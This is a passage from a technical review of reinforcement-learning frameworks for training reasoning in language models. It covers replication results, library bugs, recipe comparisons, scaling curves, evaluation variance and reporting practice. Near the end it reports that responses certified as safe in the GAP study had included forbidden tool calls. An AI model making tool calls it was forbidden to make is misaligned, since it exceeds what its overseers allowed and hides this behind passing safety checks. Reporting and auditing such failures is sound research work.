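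Open-Reasoner-Zero claims better results than DeepSeek's Qwen run in a tenth of the steps. It scored 48.1% against 47.0% on AIME 2024, 92.2% against 91.6% on MATH 500, and 55.5% against 55.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. These scores are nearly tied. The steps also aren't equivalent, because each Open-Reasoner-Zero update used 8,192 completions. If DeepSeek's Qwen run used 512 per update, Open-Reasoner-Zero would have used 1.6 times as many completions in a tenth of the steps.

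### Ten base models in veRL

Most replications used Qwen2.5 models, which can already follow instructions and often check their own work before reinforcement learning. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore trained ten base models from several families, using mostly the same settings. Each model trained on about 8,000 problems from GSM8K and MATH, with the difficulty matched to its ability. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests for seven of the models. The researchers also used GPT-4o to identify behaviours such as checking a result or abandoning a failed approach, to find out whether the models reasoned differently.

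| Base model | Before | After | Reasoning behaviours during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 5.3% | 18.6% | Rare throughout |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 22.0% | Checking and trying several cases became 3–4 times as common |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3% | 29.2% | Same as Llama |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6% | 49.6% | Checking and backtracking rose from almost none to about 50% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 12.1% | 20.9% | Mainly more division into smaller steps |
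| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3% | 55.2% | Common from the start, little change |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9% | 61.9% | Common from the start, little change |

All ten models improved, and nine wrote longer answers. The exception was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose context is limited to 4,000 tokens. But the longer answers didn't always contain more reflection. Many of Mistral-7B's answers were long because they turned into gibberish in several languages and ran to the length limit.

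The results for Qwen2.5-32B conflict with those of the DAPO team, who saw almost no checking or reflection early in training and more of it later. Different prompts could explain the conflict. The DAPO paper also gives examples of the change but doesn't count how often reflection occurred. Hu and colleagues counted reflection by searching for words such as "wait" and "recheck", but Zeng and colleagues found that this method misses much of the checking that GPT-4o identified.

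Training a wider range of models also revealed problems that may not appear with Qwen. When Zeng and colleagues penalized answers not placed in a box, training collapsed with Llama, which often failed to follow the format. Mistral-7B collapsed when trained on the harder MATH problems because it almost never earned a reward. Mistral-Small-24B was unstable with a group size of one or four completions per prompt, and scored about six points higher with 32 than with eight.

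Supervised fine-tuning on general chat data before reinforcement learning lowered the final result. Mistral-Small-24B reached 49.6% without it, 48.2% after 10 steps of fine-tuning and 33.5% after 2,000. This supports DeepSeek's decision to start from the base model, although fine-tuning on long reasoning examples might have a different effect.

Zeng and colleagues also measured the share of problems that Mistral-Small-24B solved at least once in $k$ attempts. Reinforcement learning raised this share by 13 to 30 percentage points for $k$ up to 128, so training did more than make the model favor answers it could already find in a few attempts. But the base model followed instructions poorly, so some of the gain may have come from learning to finish an answer properly.

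### How much of R1-Zero the replications reproduced

The open projects, some using PPO and others GRPO, reproduced the basic pattern of rising rewards, better test scores and usually longer answers. Two projects matched DeepSeek's result from Qwen2.5-32B. The test scores are much better evidence than the rewards, because in the DAPO team's experiments the final training reward often correlated little with accuracy on new problems.

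None of the projects in the table reproduced R1-Zero's 77.9%, and none trained a model close to its size. They also concentrated on mathematics, while DeepSeek's data included code, science and logic. *Ring-Zero* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to a base model with a trillion parameters, which is larger than R1-Zero, but most users of these frameworks could not run a project of that size.

Qwen2.5's pretraining data may also have included AIME 2024 problems. Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 36.0% on AIME 2025, 12 points lower than on AIME 2024. This gap is a reason not to treat the 2024 score as a general measure of mathematical ability, though the 2025 problems may simply have been harder.

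The results are weak evidence about which framework is best, because the runs also differed in data, length limits and algorithms. With veRL, Qwen2.5-32B scored 27.2% in SimpleRL-Zoo, 30% in DAPO's plain GRPO run and 50% in the final DAPO run. With the extended OpenRLHF, it scored 48.1%. The range within veRL is more than ten times the gap between the two frameworks' best results.

The evaluation method can have a similarly large effect on scores. SimpleRL-Zoo's Qwen2.5-Math-7B model scored 40.0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt per question but 24.0% when Zeng and colleagues averaged 32 attempts. This 16-point difference is almost as large as DAPO's entire gain over plain GRPO.

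The frameworks' defaults affected the recipes. Zeng and colleagues say that veRL used the token mean for GRPO by default. DAPO's plain GRPO run used the completion mean, so both teams ran what they called GRPO in veRL but used different losses. A PPO user who left $\lambda$ at 0.95 would have had a larger problem.

The papers on DAPO, Open-Reasoner-Zero and SimpleRL-Zoo don't test their recipes in a second framework. The closest thing to such a test is probably the precision experiment by Qi and colleagues, in which GRPO peaked 11 points higher in Oat than in veRL on the same problems.

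## How much framework choices change reported results

The clearest way to measure a framework's effect is to run the same algorithm in several libraries and change nothing else. Researchers have done this on a large scale with older reinforcement-learning libraries, which train small networks to play games or control simulated robots. For language models, most controlled comparisons instead vary settings within one framework.

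### Five versions of PPO on Atari games

*On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao et al., 2025) compared PPO in five libraries. Using the same hyperparameters, the researchers trained five agents per library on each of 56 Atari games, a total of 1,400 runs. About half of the agents trained with OpenAI's Baselines, Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL outscored a professional human tester, compared with fewer than 15% of those trained with RLlib and Tianshou. Tianshou's developers traced their library's low scores to a misleading code example in its repository, but nobody has explained RLlib's.

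The three stronger libraries, Stable Baselines3, CleanRL and Baselines, were about equal overall, but their scores differed significantly in nine games. Part of the cause was that Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL stopped each game after 108,000 frames, while Baselines allowed more. When Hundal and colleagues gave Baselines the same limit, the differences disappeared in three of the nine games. Its average score in Atlantis fell from 2.09 million to 848,000, close to the other two libraries' scores. Two other inconsistencies, in how the libraries clipped and averaged gradients, had no visible effect.

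The limit may explain more of the differences than three games out of nine suggests. With 56 games and a 5% threshold, about three would differ significantly by chance alone. If Hundal and colleagues had applied a Bonferroni correction, four of the nine games would have differed significantly before the change and only one afterwards.

They also repeated three experiments from a 2017 study that recommended settings for DDPG, an algorithm for continuous control. With another library's version of DDPG, the recommended batch size was still the best, but the recommended network size and reward scale no longer beat all the alternatives. The best settings can therefore depend on which library is used.

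### Two faults that weakened supervised baselines

The best evidence of this kind for language models concerns supervised fine-tuning. Several papers proposed mixed-policy methods, which train on expert solutions and the model's own attempts together, and reported better results than the usual sequence of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found that software bugs had weakened some of the supervised baselines in these comparisons.

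The more serious fault was in DeepSpeed. It affected runs that used ZeRO stage 1 or 2, kept the optimizer in CPU memory and divided each batch into micro-batches. DeepSpeed copied only the first micro-batch's gradients to the CPU, so the optimizer never received the rest. With eight micro-batches per update, seven eighths of the data would have had no effect. Affected runs didn't crash, but their gradient norms were unusually low. The second fault was the averaging error described earlier, in which the trainer averages each micro-batch separately. OpenRLHF still had it in April 2026.

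Limozin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 46,000 problems with solutions from DeepSeek-R1, using three seeds for each setup. The last column shows the mean score across five mathematics tests and one general-knowledge test, with standard deviations across seeds.

| Setup | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both faults | 25.8 | 48.3 ± 0.8 |
| Averaging fixed | 28.7 | 49.1 ± 0.9 |
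| Optimizer fixed | 35.1 | 53.4 ± 0.4 |
| Both fixed | 34.9 | 54.0 ± 0.2 |
| veRL | 33.6 | 53.8 ± 0.1 |

The optimizer fault accounts for nearly all of the 5.7-point loss. Fixing the averaging added only 0.6 to 0.8 points, a gain too small to distinguish reliably from chance with three seeds. After both fixes, the OpenRLHF and veRL results differed by at most 0.2 points, so two independently written frameworks can give nearly the same result.

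The faults biased the comparisons because the mixed-policy methods ran in veRL, which doesn't use DeepSpeed, while some of the baselines ran in the affected software. Without the faults, supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO averaged 57.0 on six mathematics tests, 3.8 points above the published score of SRFT, the best mixed-policy method (53.2). That lead is less certain than the effect of the faults, because it compares a new run with another team's published score. When Limozin and colleagues reran LUFFY, another mixed-policy method, it scored 3.8 points below its published result, a gap as large as their lead over SRFT. SRFT had the higher average on three tests outside mathematics, 62.5 against 59.9.

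The DeepSpeed fault dates from September 2024, and the library now includes Limozin and colleagues' fix. A user who upgraded to an affected version could have got a worse model from an unchanged script. Because the fault is in the optimizer code, it could also have affected DPO and PPO runs with the same memory settings.

### Tricks that depend on the model

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, tested popular changes to GRPO and PPO in a single framework, Alibaba's ROLL. They are a different team from those behind Dr. GRPO and the KL experiments. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, starting from both base models and aligned (already post-trained) models. Each batch had 128 prompts with eight completions each. The training sets contained about 5,000 easy, medium or hard mathematics problems.

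| Change | Where it helped | Where it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Clip-higher | Aligned models | Base models, where it had little effect or lowered accuracy |
| Token mean instead of completion mean | Base models | The aligned 8B model, which usually did better with the completion mean |
| No division by the standard deviation | Easy problems, where most rewards were the same | Hard problems, where it made little difference |
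| Leaving truncated completions out of the loss | A limit of 8,000 tokens | A limit of 20,000 tokens |

These results could explain why papers recommend opposite settings. They also conflict with the DAPO experiment, in which clip-higher added two points to a 32-billion-parameter base model. The best clipping limit also varied with model size. The aligned 4-billion-parameter model did best at 0.32, the highest value tested, and the aligned 8-billion-parameter model did best at 0.28.

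Liu and colleagues then combined two changes, the token mean and a standard deviation computed over the whole batch. On base models, the combination outperformed both GRPO and the full DAPO recipe. The size of the improvement is hard to judge because they published training curves rather than tables of scores, and their sample configuration lists a single seed. For aligned models, further training added only about two percentage points of accuracy, which left little room for any trick to make a difference.

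### Which choices raise the ceiling

A short test can favour the wrong setting if one recipe learns quickly but stops improving early. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on this problem, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model. They fitted each run's accuracy on 1,000 held-out mathematics problems to the curve

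$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_C$ is the accuracy after $C$ GPU-hours, $R_0$ is the starting accuracy, and $A$ is the ceiling the run approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the number of GPU-hours at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose two recipes start at 0.30, both with $B = 2$. The first has a ceiling of 0.50 and reaches its midpoint after 1,000 hours. The second has a ceiling of 0.60 and reaches its midpoint after 4,000 hours. After 1,000 hours, the first leads 0.40 to 0.32. After 16,000 hours, the second leads 0.58 to 0.50.

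Khatri and colleagues started from a method close to GRPO and tested one change to the algorithm at a time. They combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL, which they then used to test batch size, generation length and group size. The table includes results from both stages:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Computing the output layer in 32-bit precision | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
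| CISPO or GSPO instead of DAPO's loss | Much higher ceiling |
| Larger batches | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| Generation limit of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| PipelineRL instead of several updates per round of generation | Faster, with about the same ceiling |
| Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, the batch's or neither | Similar results |
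| Group size, with the same total batch | Almost no effect |

They also reversed ScaleRL's algorithmic choices one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Most runs approached about the same ceiling. Going back to DAPO's loss mainly slowed learning, lowering $B$ from 2.01 to 1.77. The 32-bit output layer made little difference to this model but helped a larger MoE model. A setting's effect therefore depends on the rest of the recipe. The 32-bit layer reduces the mismatch between rollout engine and trainer, a mismatch that may do less harm when CISPO limits each token's weight.

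Three runs of ScaleRL gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other. The 0.09 gain from the 32-bit layer is well outside that range, but the range may be wider for less stable recipes. Many of the first tests also lasted only 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, so their ceilings were partly extrapolations. For ScaleRL's longest run, though, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the accuracy at 100,000.

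### Rankings that change with model size

Li, whose test of 20 DPO losses appears above, also compared eight training methods on Qwen2.5 models of four sizes in the same framework, oxRL. These are some of the GSM8K scores:

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B (LoRA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
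| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| GRPO variant | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |

SimPO was the worst of the three offline methods at every size up to 3 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion. Li attributes the reversal to model size. LoRA is an unlikely cause because it gave nearly the same scores as full training at 3 billion parameters.

The rule for extracting answers explains much of the reversal. The scores in the table count an answer only if it has the required format. With a more flexible rule, the untrained 3-billion-parameter model scores 62.9% instead of 10.7%. At 7 billion parameters, by Li's figures, the flexible rule lowers SimPO's score by 4.9 points and raises the score for supervised fine-tuning by 3.9. That would put them at about 80.9% and 80.3%, cutting SimPO's lead from 9.4 points to about 0.6. SimPO may mainly have taught the larger model to put its answers in the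 required format.

Differences between methods also shrank on problems unlike the training data. All the models trained on GSM8K questions. At 1.5 billion parameters, the five main methods differed by up to 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.54 points on MATH.

### Seeds, hyperparameters and grading

The experiments use different models and tests, so the sizes in this table are only roughly comparable:

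| What changed | What stayed the same | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF before and after both fixes | Model, data and settings | 5.7 points |
| Corrected OpenRLHF or veRL | Model, data and settings | 0.2 points |
| Learning rate, batch size and schedule | Model and data | 5.5 points |
| Random seed, for DPO at 1.5B | Everything else | Standard deviation of 2.3 points |
| Strict or flexible reading of answers | The 3B model before training | 52 points |

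The third row comes from the supervised baseline in the SRFT paper, which used a tenth of the learning rate and twice the batch size of the other papers. When Limozin and colleagues reproduced those settings, the average score was 48.3, the same as with the two faults, so a poorly tuned baseline can mislead readers as much as those faults can.

Grading can also change which model appears better. Masters and colleagues applied different scoring rules to the same saved outputs. On MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, 34.2% of attempts succeeded under one definition of success and 13.3% under another. On τ-bench, a test of tool use, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swapped rank order when the grader changed. Masters and colleagues also cite an older case in which the same LLaMA-65B weights scored 63.7 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, with one evaluation program and 48.8 with another.

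Small tests add random error. Verma describes an evaluation whose ranking changed when it grew from 36 to 500 samples. For a model that answers half the questions correctly, the standard error is 8.3 percentage points with 36 questions and 2.2 with 500. Training reward can't replace a good test, since in another of Verma's runs it rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

### What a paper needs to report

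To let others repeat a run, a paper or its code release should include:

- the exact versions of the framework and the libraries beneath it, including DeepSpeed, PyTorch and the rollout engine, with the number and type of GPUs
- the complete configuration, including every default, the micro-batch size and whether the optimizer was in CPU memory
- the loss written out as a formula, with its averaging rule, clipping limits, KL term and any correction for mismatch
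- the training data, the chat template and the code that calculates rewards
- the score for every seed, and how much tuning the baseline and the new method each received
- the evaluation prompt, sampling temperature, number of attempts, and rule for extracting answers
- the number of completions that failed, reached the length limit or were missing from the average

The formula matters because the same name can refer to different rules. Khatri and colleagues describe DAPO's rule as giving every prompt equal weight, while TRL's `dapo` option averages over tokens. Baselines also need to run in the same framework as the new method, or in a second one as a check. Limozin and colleagues confirmed their fixes by comparing against veRL.

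Even with all this information, another team may get a different training curve because of the rounding differences described earlier, so a fair replication compares averages over several seeds.

Masters and colleagues also recommend publishing a "rollout card", which contains the rollouts, the scoring code and a list of everything the score leaves out. Other researchers can then apply a different scoring rule or ask a new question without repeating the run. When Masters and colleagues reanalysed public records from GAP, a study of tool safety, they found that 20.6% of the responses certified as safe had included forbidden tool calls.
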